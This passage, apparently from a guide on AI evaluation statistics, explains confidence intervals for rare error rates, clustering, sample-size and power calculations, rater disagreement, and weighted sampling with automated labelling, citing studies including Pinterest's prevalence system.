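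Coverage is easy to calculate when we know the true rate. In the worked case with a perfect rater, the Wilson interval (explained below) includes the true 3% whenever the sample has between 2 and 10 errors. That happens in 94.4% of samples, so the interval's coverage is 94.4%. Because errors come in whole numbers, coverage jumps as the true rate changes and can't be exactly 95% at every rate.

### The textbook interval

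Most introductory courses teach the *Wald interval*. For *x* errors in *n* items, with an observed rate p̂ = x / n, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Seven errors in 200 items give a rate of 3.5% plus or minus 2.5 points, or 1.0% to 6.0%. Two errors give an interval of −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the model never fails. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of AI agents that operate computers, where an agent may succeed on all of a few runs or fail on all of them.

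The Wald formula estimates chance variation from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain few errors produces both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If the true rate is 1%, about 13% of samples of 200 contain no errors, and the interval contains the true rate only 87% of the time. That falls to 63% at a true rate of 0.5% and rises to 93% at the worked case's 3%. When the interval misses the true rate of a rare error, it is usually too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. At 3%, nearly nine in ten of the misses lie entirely below the true rate.

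A larger sample doesn't reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that at a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage climbs to 94.5% with 591 items and then drops to 79.2% with 592. It drops because, with 592 items, the interval for one error ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of samples contain exactly one error. They also show that coverage can fall to 87.5% or lower, however many items there are, even when the expected number of errors is at least five, a condition that textbooks often say makes the interval safe.

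### What zero errors can rule out

A sample without errors does limit the true rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a sample is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

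p ≈ 3 / n

If a team finds no errors in *n* items, it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. For 200 items, the limit is 1.5% (1.49% before rounding), which is half the rate in the worked case but still allows about one error in every 67 outputs.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of complication-free operations or haven't yet had a disaster themselves. The rule gives a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, so the 3 becomes 3.7 and the limit for 200 items rises to 1.8%.

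### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, changes one thing about the Wald interval. It calculates the chance variation from each candidate true rate *p* instead of from the observed rate, and keeps every *p* that satisfies

|x/n − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *z* is 1.96. Solving for *p* gives

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

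Since z² is about 4, the interval's centre is roughly the rate we would get after adding two errors and two error-free items to the sample. If the sample has no errors, the interval runs from zero to z² / (n + z²).

The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, uses exact probabilities. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a sample would contain *x* errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would contain *x* or more only 2.5% of the time. A spreadsheet can find both with the inverse of the beta distribution, a distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

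lower = BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1)

upper = BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x)

The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian. Its prior carries the weight of half an error and half a sound item, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the updated distribution:

lower = BETA.INV(0.025, x + ½, n − x + ½)

upper = BETA.INV(0.975, x + ½, n − x + ½)

When there are no errors, the lower limit of both beta-based intervals is zero by definition.

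| Method | 0 errors in 200 | 2 errors in 200 | 7 errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 2.4% | 1.0% to 6.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 3.6% | 1.4% to 7.1% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 3.2% | 1.6% to 6.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | at most 1.5% | at most 3.1% | at most 6.5% |

The better intervals for seven errors extend further above the observed 3.5% than below it. A true rate of 6% would produce seven or fewer errors in about 8% of samples, while a true rate of 1%, which is just as far from 3.5%, would produce seven or more in only about 0.4%.

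The last column is close to the main result of the math study by Uesato and colleagues, whose raters each flagged about 3.4% of some 190 solutions. If every flag were right, the Wilson interval for that model's trace error rate would be 1.6% to 7.0%. The published range of 0.0% to 6.8% is similar by coincidence, since it reflects only disagreement between raters.

The choice of interval method makes little difference for the same study's final-answer errors. With 168 wrong answers in 1,319 problems, the Wald interval is 10.9% to 14.5% and the Wilson interval is 11.0% to 14.6%.

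### A safety bound or a description

Someone who promises that an error rate is below a limit needs a method that reaches its stated coverage at every true rate. Clopper-Pearson does, since the coverage of its 95% interval is never below 95%. For an "at most" claim, the one-sided version is the natural choice. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than most true rates require, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't need the guarantee.

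An interval that describes how a model did usually only needs coverage close to 95% on average. The Wilson and Jeffreys methods both achieve this with shorter intervals, but their coverage drops at some very low true rates. In large samples, Wilson's coverage falls to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.18 divided by *n*, which is 0.09% for 200 items. At that rate, about 16% of samples contain at least one error, and a single error puts the lower limit just above the true rate. The interval then overstates the error rate, which is less dangerous than understating it. Wilson's upper limits are nearly the same as Clopper-Pearson's in the table, so the choice between them matters little to a reader who needs only the upper limit.

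The Jeffreys upper limit for zero errors is harder to defend as a safety bound. For 200 items it is 1.2%, but a model with a true error rate of 1.3% would complete all 200 without an error about 7% of the time, well above the intended 2.5%. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing that one limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is 1.8%. For samples of more than 40 items, they recommend the *Agresti-Coull interval* because it is easy to remember. It applies the Wald formula after adding about two errors and two sound items. This is a clear improvement on Wald, but the upper limit for no errors in 200 items is 2.3%, which is higher than necessary.

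Recent simulations of AI evaluations agree with older statistical research. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) generated small sets of pass/fail results at twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98% and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst setting | Average width (percentage points) |
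|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 |

Wald's average coverage was 69.1% with 15 items and 91.3% with 100. The *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the observed items and measures how the rate varies among them, did no better than Wald, with average coverage of 82.5%. It can't measure the uncertainty when a sample has no errors, because every new sample drawn from it will have none either. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items and recommends Wilson for a single pass rate.

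### When items come in groups

All the intervals so far assume that the items are independent, meaning that once we know the overall rate, an error on one item doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. Safety tests often break this assumption. A team may sample several answers to each prompt, translate one question into ten languages, or reword one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) fifty times. A jailbreak that works in one wording will probably work in many of the others, so fifty wordings provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated attacks.

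The *design effect* measures the loss. For groups of *m* items each, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. It is 0 if items in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

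Suppose the 200 items are five answers to each of 40 prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective sample size is about 67. If seven of the 200 answers are errors, the rate is still 3.5%, but the Wilson interval widens from 1.7–7.0% to 1.1–11.0%. If there are no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.5% instead of 1.5%.

Sampling more answers to the same prompts soon stops helping, because each prompt counts as at most 1/ρ independent items, or two in this example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes ρ one third. Four answers per question then halve the variance of the score, as much as doubling the number of questions would, and even unlimited answers could only cut it by two thirds. Miller therefore warns against treating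 the answers as separate questions. The correct calculation averages the answers to each question first, then measures the variation between those averages.

The effect of drawing several problems from the same source depends on the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used math problems generated from templates, where variants of a template share a story but have different names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary confidence intervals were equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The intraclass correlation, which measures how similar results are within a template, was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software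 projects, the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.03. But many tasks can come from one project, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Failures in the math test were much more common than in the worked case, so these correlations may not carry over to rare errors. ρ could be close to zero if a model's few errors are isolated accidents, or high if they all come from one kind of prompt on which it reliably fails.

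### Reconciling two recommendations

Miller recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For yes-or-no labels, this gives the Wald interval. For grouped questions, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group. If both items in a pair tend to be above or below the average together, the standard error grows. On results from Anthropic's models, it grew by a factor of 3.05 for DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, and 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages. With a factor of 1.88, MGSM's 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

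Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued against this use of the central limit theorem in 2025. According to Qiu's summary of their work, intervals that rely on the theorem are unreliable for evaluations with a few hundred items or fewer. Arawjo's coverage figures for the Wald interval support their argument.

The two recommendations are compatible because clustering determines how much independent evidence a test contains, while the choice of interval determines how to calculate limits from a small amount of evidence. Miller also states that the theorem needs a large number of questions. When errors are rare, "a few hundred" is too few to rely on it, as the drop in coverage at 592 items shows. The number of errors is a better guide than the number of items to whether the theorem can be trusted, and seven errors are too few to trust it.

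A team can make both corrections by using the effective sample size in place of *n* in the Wilson formula. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested this approach on simulated texts, several by each person, and found that the number of groups matters too. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the effective sample size alone gave the Agresti-Coull interval a coverage of 93.0%. Multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96 / *t*)², where *t* is the value that replaces 1.96 when there are few groups, raised coverage to 94.7%, and this adjustment worked similarly for the Wilson interval. For 40 prompts, *t* is 2.02, so the effective sample size in the example falls from 67 to 63 and the interval becomes 1.0% to 11.4%.

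ρ is hard to estimate. Seven errors are far too few to show whether errors cluster, and with no errors the clustered standard error is zero, just like the ordinary one. The estimate has to come from other data, such as earlier results on similar prompts. In Qiu's math test, widening the intervals with a correlation estimated from other questions restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates from the test itself reached only 85% when there were 10 templates. A team without earlier results can make the most cautious assumption and count each prompt once. If 40 prompts then produce no errors, the true share of prompts that produce errors could still be as high as about 7%.

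### What the interval leaves out

Even a well-chosen interval accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. If raters make mistakes, it applies to the measured rate, and the true rate needs the wider intervals described earlier. The interval also leaves out the variation from using different raters.

The interval also applies only to the kind of items that the team sampled. Miller treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Difficult prompts written by hand aren't a random sample of what users ask, so no formula can derive the error rate in ordinary use from results on them. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, had a similar problem when they used keyword searches to estimate how much content on six platforms was false or misleading. They used the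 Wilson interval for sampling error. Separately, they simulated mistakes and disagreements among fact-checkers and resampled the keywords. The choice of keywords could add more uncertainty than sampling did. Resampling keywords can't account for posts that none of them would find, just as resampling prompts can't show how a model responds to a kind of request that nobody included.

Choices made after seeing the results can invalidate an interval even if no labels change. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 3%, on separate samples of 200 items. For each version, the Wilson interval lies entirely below 3% in only 1.6% of samples. If the team publishes only the version with the fewest errors, the published interval lies entirely below 3% in 15% of cases. The same problem arises when a team adds items until the rate looks good, or decides what counts as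 an error after reading the outputs.

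## How many items and how many raters are needed?

Before a study, a team can calculate how many items it needs to detect a difference between two models. The calculation starts from *power*, the probability that the study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. A difference usually counts as detected when the *p-value* is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of that size.

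### Items needed to compare two models

Suppose a team judges *n* separate items from each of two models with true error rates p₁ and p₂, and every label is correct. The standard error of the gap between the observed rates is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

An observed gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all studies would fall short by chance. For 80% of them to succeed, the true gap must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in total. Squaring 2.8 gives about 7.85, so

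n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True error rates | Items per model | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 4% | 180 | 21 and 7 |
| 6% and 3% | 750 | 45 and 22 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 3.8% and 3.4% | 34,000 | 1,290 and 1,160 |

Detecting that a rare error rate has halved takes about 70 errors in total, however rare the errors are. Small gaps require far more items because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The last row uses the published averages for the two best models in the math study by Uesato and colleagues. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference would take 34,000 solutions per model, but the GSM8K test set has only 1,319 problems.

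These numbers are slightly too low when counts are small. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter and better suited to small counts, needs roughly 200 items per model to distinguish error rates of 12% and 4%, and 1,240 to distinguish 4% and 2%. If the items come in groups, the team also has to multiply the number of items by the design effect.

### What rater mistakes do to the sample size

With raters like the one in the worked case, true rates of 4% and 2% appear as 5.7% and 4.3%. Detecting the difference then takes about 4,160 items per model, compared with 1,140 if the raters made no errors.

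Part of the increase comes from the raters' mistakes, which shrink the measured gap between the models to J, or 0.67, times its true size. This multiplies the required sample by 1/J², or 2.2. The rest comes from false flags on sound items, which add chance variation to both measured rates and multiply the requirement by another 1.6. False flags increase the requirement more than misses do here. The team would need about 1,640 items per model if the raters missed 30% of errors but never flagged a sound item, and about 2,320 if they caught every error but flagged 3% of sound items.

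| True error rates | Measured rates | Items per model | Increase over perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 4% | 11.0% and 5.7% | 415 | 2.3 times |
| 6% and 3% | 7.0% and 5.0% | 2,190 | 2.9 times |
| 4% and 2% | 5.7% and 4.3% | 4,160 | 3.7 times |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.7% and 3.3% | 47,300 | 10 times |
| 3.8% and 3.4% | 5.5% and 5.3% | 112,000 | 3.3 times |

Rater mistakes increase the number of items needed, and the increase is larger when errors are rarer, because raters still falsely flag about as many items while there are fewer real errors to find. A team that ignores rater mistakes when choosing its sample size and judges 1,140 items per model has only a 31% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 2%.

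Many studies can't choose their sample size freely, so it helps to calculate the smallest difference their sample can reliably detect. Suppose a team compares two models using 200 items per model and perfect labels. If the better model has a 4% error rate, the team has 80% power only if the worse model's rate is at least 11.4%. With the worked case's raters, that minimum rises to about 16%.

### Testing both models on the same prompts

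Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the sample size needed. *McNemar's test*, the standard test for such paired results, uses only the prompts on which exactly one model makes an error, so prompts on which both or neither err add no noise to the comparison. In the most favourable case, the better model fails only on prompts where the worse one also fails, and about 400 prompts are enough to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 2% one.

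Rater mistakes remove most of this advantage, because a rater may flag one model's answer and pass the other's even when both are equally good. With the raters from the worked case, the requirement in the same favourable case would rise to about 3,400 prompts, not much below the 4,160 items per model needed for an unpaired comparison.

### Showing that a rate is low

Showing that one model's error rate is below some limit takes fewer items than comparing models. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned such a check for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They wanted to know how many transcripts a reviewer must read without finding a flaw to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more.

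With perfect reviewers, the rule of three gives 3 / 0.05, or 60 transcripts. Reviewers who catch only a share of the flaws need more:

n = 3 / (limit × sensitivity)

Mohl and colleagues assumed that people catch 80% of flaws and automated scanners catch 50%, which gives sample sizes of 75 transcripts for human review and 120 for automated scanning. At the worked case's sensitivity of 70%, a 5% limit requires about 86 items and a 1% limit about 430.

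This calculation assumes that someone rechecks every flag and removes the false ones. Mohl and colleagues warn that without this step the sample would have to be much larger. The rater in the worked case would flag at least one of 75 flawless transcripts about 90% of the time, so a sound benchmark would usually fail the check if nobody removed the false flags.

Measuring the sensitivity takes many more items. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed flaws for a useful estimate. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, finding that many means reading about 1,000 transcripts. At the 3% rate in the worked case, it means reading more than 3,300.

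### How small earlier studies were

Language researchers rarely made such calculations. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 117 comparisons, taken from papers at a 2019 conference, in which people had rated the output of language systems. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item.

Card and colleagues estimated the power of these designs by simulation, a method that also works when no simple formula exists. They assumed a true difference between two systems, generated thousands of artificial datasets with realistic variation between items and raters, and counted how often a test found the difference. With three raters and 100 items, a typical study had adequate power to detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences found in underpowered studies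 also tend to be larger than the true differences.

Card and colleagues studied an earlier generation of systems, but their warning about simulations still applies. A simulation with identical raters may overestimate statistical power, because real raters differ in how harshly they judge and in what they notice.

### The case for many ratings per item

A team with a fixed budget for labels has to choose between judging more items (*N*) and collecting more ratings per item (*K*). Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this choice with a simulation:

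1. They fitted a statistical model to real ratings, describing how much items differ and how much raters differ about the same item.
2. From this model they drew *N* items with *K* human ratings each. They gave one simulated AI model responses from the same distributions and a second one slightly distorted responses, so the first was better by design.
3. They measured how far each AI model's responses were from the human ratings and took the difference.
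4. They repeated this thousands of times, then did the same after mixing the two models' responses so that neither was better. The p-value came from comparing the two sets of results.

The data included 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 3,057 tweets rated for offensiveness. For a measure based on the distance between a model's average response and the average human rating, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items, in some settings up to 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, this measure needed at least 25 ratings per item to show a significant difference. For a measure that only counts which model is closer on each item, adding items helped more.

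These two datasets had only five ratings per item, so the results for 100 ratings depend on the fitted model rather than observed ratings. Homan and colleagues also assumed that a new group of people rated each item.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". It tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings on five labelled datasets, including the DICES conversations. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to separate the models on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) advises that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion.

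With one rating per item, the human "average" may be far from what most people think, which makes even a perfect model look wrong. Because a model's distance from that average can't be negative, these errors add up across items instead of cancelling, and only more ratings per item can reduce them. By contrast, an error rate is a simple average of labels, so a false flag on one item and a miss on another partly offset each other.

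The figure of 1,000 ratings shouldn't be applied to rare errors. The simulations distorted 10% to 40% of the second model's response probabilities or labels, a much larger difference than the one between error rates of 4% and 2%. Korn and Welty mention tests on lopsided data, such as email that is 99% spam, but they don't report separate results for these tests in their summary.

### When the same people rate many items

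In most studies, each rater judges many items, so one strict rater can affect dozens of labels. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by resampling real ratings in two ways. One method drew ratings separately for each item, while the other drew a group of raters and kept it the same across all items.

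On DICES, tracking raters in the simulation raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 when 30% of the worse model's labels were distorted and there were 5,000 ratings (40 on each of 125 conversations). With 20% of the labels distorted, the simulation found a significant difference in accuracy at 25,000 ratings without tracking, but found none even at 50,000 with it. On the toxicity comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, tracking raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

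Ignoring shared raters overstates power because it treats every label as fresh evidence. If a simulation draws raters separately for each item, strict and lenient people balance out over the whole study. In a real study, a team may happen to hire mostly strict raters, and more items from the same people won't correct that. The variance of a measured rate therefore has two parts:

variance = (label variance / number of items) + (variance between raters / number of raters)

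The second part stays the same however many items the team adds.

Suppose half of all raters wrongly flag 1% of sound items and the other half flag 5%, for an average of 3%, as in the worked case. A team hires three raters to judge 4,160 items from one model and three other raters to judge the same number from another. If the models are equally good, an ordinary test will find a significant difference in about 60% of such studies, because the two groups often contain different numbers of strict raters. If the same people judge both models, their strictness affects both rates almost equally, so it largely cancels out in the comparison.

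Even when the same people rate every model, they can differ in which model's style they prefer. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured such differences by having 60 people rate 500 summaries of news articles, with three people judging each summary. They then simulated studies of equally good systems. When the same three people judged everything, statistical tests that didn't account for shared raters found a false difference in about 40% of studies instead of the intended 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was only about three percentage points above 5%.

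Steen and Markert recommend either averaging the labels from each separate group of raters before testing or using a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates how much raters and items vary. Neither method makes up for too few raters. In their simulations, statistical power dropped sharply when there were few raters, even though the number of labels stayed the same.

### The case for one rating per item

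Steen and Markert also found that, for a fixed number of labels, studies with one rating per summary had more statistical power than studies with several. In the one-rating studies, each rater had a separate set of articles and judged every system's summary of them. This spreads the labels over more articles while still having each rater compare all the systems.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets, and checked how often repeating a study would give the same direction for every significant difference. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per item on half as many documents.

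Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document also improved stability, roughly doubling it in the English-German data compared with assigning translations freely. Riley and colleagues caution that the best number of ratings depends on whether items or raters vary more, and that their results come from expert raters and at most three ratings per item.

The two groups of studies conflict less than they seem to, because Steen and Markert and Riley and colleagues compared average scores, while the strongest results for many ratings concern distances from the spread of human opinion. For an average, several ratings of one item behave like items from the same group, so the design effect applies. If the raters are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, kappa takes the place of the intraclass correlation. Compared with one rating per item, the number of labels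 needed for the same precision grows by a factor of

1 + (K − 1) × kappa

A second rating of the same item adds little if raters almost always agree, but it is nearly as useful as a new item if they often disagree. With a kappa of 0.9, three ratings per item take 2.8 times as many labels as one rating per item to reach the same precision. With the worked case's kappa of 0.27, they take only 1.55 times as many. Rare errors lower kappa, so they make repeated ratings less wasteful.

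### A fixed budget in the worked case

The formula applies when ratings are averaged, but not when raters vote or when only selected items are rechecked. The next table gives the sample needed to detect a difference between 4% and 2% with 80% power, assuming raters like those in the worked case.

| Design | Items per model | Labels per model |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per item | 4,160 | 4,160 |
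| Two ratings, averaged | 2,650 | 5,300 |
| Three ratings, averaged | 2,140 | 6,430 |
| Three ratings, majority vote | 1,630 | 4,890 |
| Two ratings, and a third only to break ties | 1,630 | 3,370 |
| One rating, and a second only for flagged items; both must flag | 2,510 | 2,640 |

If every item gets the same number of ratings, one rating per item is the cheapest design. But a team can do better by adding ratings only where they might change the result. Rechecking flagged items cuts the number of labels by more than a third, because only about 5% of items need a second rating and that rating removes most false flags.

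Rechecking works less well when raters wrongly flag the same items. If some sound items are borderline, as in the earlier examples, the last design needs about 3,580 labels per model, only modestly fewer than with one rating per item. The design also counts only about half of the real errors, so it is suitable for comparing models whose errors are equally easy to spot, but not for reporting either model's error rate.

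The best split between items and ratings per item changes when a team wants to estimate one model's error rate. Suppose the team can collect 600 labels and the true rate is 3%. With one rating on each of 600 items, the measured rate is typically off by 2.2 percentage points, mostly because of false flags. With a majority vote of three raters on each of 200 items, it is typically off by 1.2 points. Even if the team knew the raters' exact accuracy and used it to correct the rate from the 600 single ratings, the corrected rate would typically be off by 1.3 points.

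Items can also cost money. A tester may spend an hour writing an attack that a rater can judge in a few minutes. If the team averages its ratings, the most efficient number per item is

K = √[(cost of an item / cost of a rating) × (1 − kappa) / kappa]

In the worked case, this gives one or two ratings per item if an item costs as much as a rating, and about five if an item costs ten times as much. When the supply of items is fixed, extra ratings may be the only way to gain power. With 1,630 items per model, one rating per item gives 42% power to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 2% rate, while a majority vote of three ratings gives 80%.

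A study with only one rating per item can't show how often its raters disagree. At the worked case's kappa, the math study's roughly 400 labels per model are as precise as single labels on about 315 solutions, so using some of them as second labels lost about a fifth of the possible precision. Without the second labels, though, readers wouldn't know how little the raters agreed about the headline model.

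A compromise is to rate every item once and a random sample of them twice. The sample can't be very small, because two raters rarely flag the same item. In the worked case, both raters would flag only about nine of 600 items rated twice.

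## Can targeted sampling and automated judges save human labels?

When errors are rare, people spend most of their time labelling outputs that have none. A classifier or language model can reduce this work by scoring every output. The scores can determine which outputs people label, or they can serve as the labels while people check a sample. Both approaches can give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but how well they work depends on the errors the model misses.

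### Sampling suspicious items more heavily

Suppose a team has 10,000 outputs, 300 of which are errors, and an automated classifier as accurate as the rater in the worked case. The classifier flags 500 outputs, including 210 of the errors, and passes 9,500, including the other 90. An expert who is never wrong can label 400 outputs.

If the expert labels 200 outputs from each group, they will find about 84 errors among the flagged outputs and two among the rest. Of course, 86 errors in 400 labels doesn't mean that the model's error rate is 21.5%, since the team deliberately chose suspicious outputs. To correct for this, each output counts as the inverse of its selection probability. A flagged output counts as 500/200, or 2.5, and an unflagged one as 9,500/200, or 47.5:

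(2.5 × 84 + 47.5 × 2) / 10,000 = 3.05%

The same method works for any set of known selection probabilities. An item with selection probability π appears in that share of repeated samples and counts as 1/π when it does, so on average it counts once. A poor classifier doesn't bias the result as long as every item has some chance of selection.

The classifier's quality does affect the estimate's precision. The next table shows the estimate and a Wald-type 95% interval when the expert finds 84 errors among the flagged outputs and different numbers among the unflagged ones.

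| Errors found among 200 unflagged outputs | Share of samples | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 2.1% | 1.8% to 2.4% |
| 1 | 29% | 2.6% | 1.6% to 3.5% |
| 2 | 27% | 3.1% | 1.7% to 4.4% |
| 3 | 17% | 3.5% | 1.9% to 5.1% |
| 4 | 8% | 4.0% | 2.2% to 5.8% |

One error in the unflagged group adds as much to the estimate as 19 errors in the flagged group, and the unflagged group contributes about 96% of the variance. Finding no errors there is the most dangerous result, because the estimate is then too low and the interval is at its narrowest. The interval contains the true rate of 3% in only about 85% of samples. A team that finds no errors in the unflagged group should instead use an upper limit for a count of zero, which is 1.8% for 200 items and allows a total error rate of up to about 3.8%.

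The most efficient split of 400 labels is about 85 for flagged outputs and 315 for unflagged ones. This gives a standard error of 0.57 percentage points, compared with 0.66 for an even split and 0.84 for a simple random sample. It also reduces the chance of finding no missed errors to 5%, from 15% with the even split.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients who test positive. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives an example in which an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records, confirming 49 of the flagged cases and finding three that the algorithm missed. The algorithm's sensitivity appears to be 94% without weights but falls to 62% with them, because each missed case stands for 20 patients and each confirmed case for only two.

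Weighting removes this bias, but a single case can still change the estimate substantially. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which doctors biopsy 40 of 400 patients with normal scans. Finding one cancer instead of two among those 40 raises the scan's corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10%. The 95% intervals for a related measure of the test's accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

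Newer methods let a model choose items one at a time and learn from each label. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested three of them on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in 63%, 65% and 82% of runs, compared with 92% for simple random sampling. The initial model had given 39 of the fraudulent payments a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without these payments made both the estimate and its standard error too small, as in the first row of the table above. Coverage was low even though all three methods spread half of the selection probability evenly over the payments. On seven other datasets, coverage was close to 95%, but on two of those, the method Wu and colleagues propose was less precise than simple random sampling.

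### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest combines targeted sampling with automated labels. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, so each violating post counts in proportion to its views.

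Existing safety models give each post a risk score, which affects only its chance of selection:

sampling weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

selection probability = sampling weight / sum of all sampling weights

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk influence selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives every viewed post some chance of selection. Posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. To draw the sample from a stream of tens of millions of posts, the system generates a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates −log(U) / weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results.

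A language model that can read text and images then labels each sampled post as violating (1) or not (0). The estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums:

prevalence = sum of (views × label / probability) / sum of (views / probability)

When both exponents are 1, views cancel out of each post's weight in this ratio, so the weight is the inverse of the post's risk score (apart from ε). A violating post with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.90. The same sample can give separate estimates for each country or part of the site if the calculation uses only the views from there.

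For the standard error, the system calculates a residual for each post:

residual = views × (label − prevalence) / probability

The standard error is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by √m, where *m* is the number of sampled posts, and by the average of views / probability. Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size. With *a* standing for a post's views / probability, it is

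effective sample size = (sum of a)² / sum of a²

This equals *m* when all posts count equally and falls when a few dominate.

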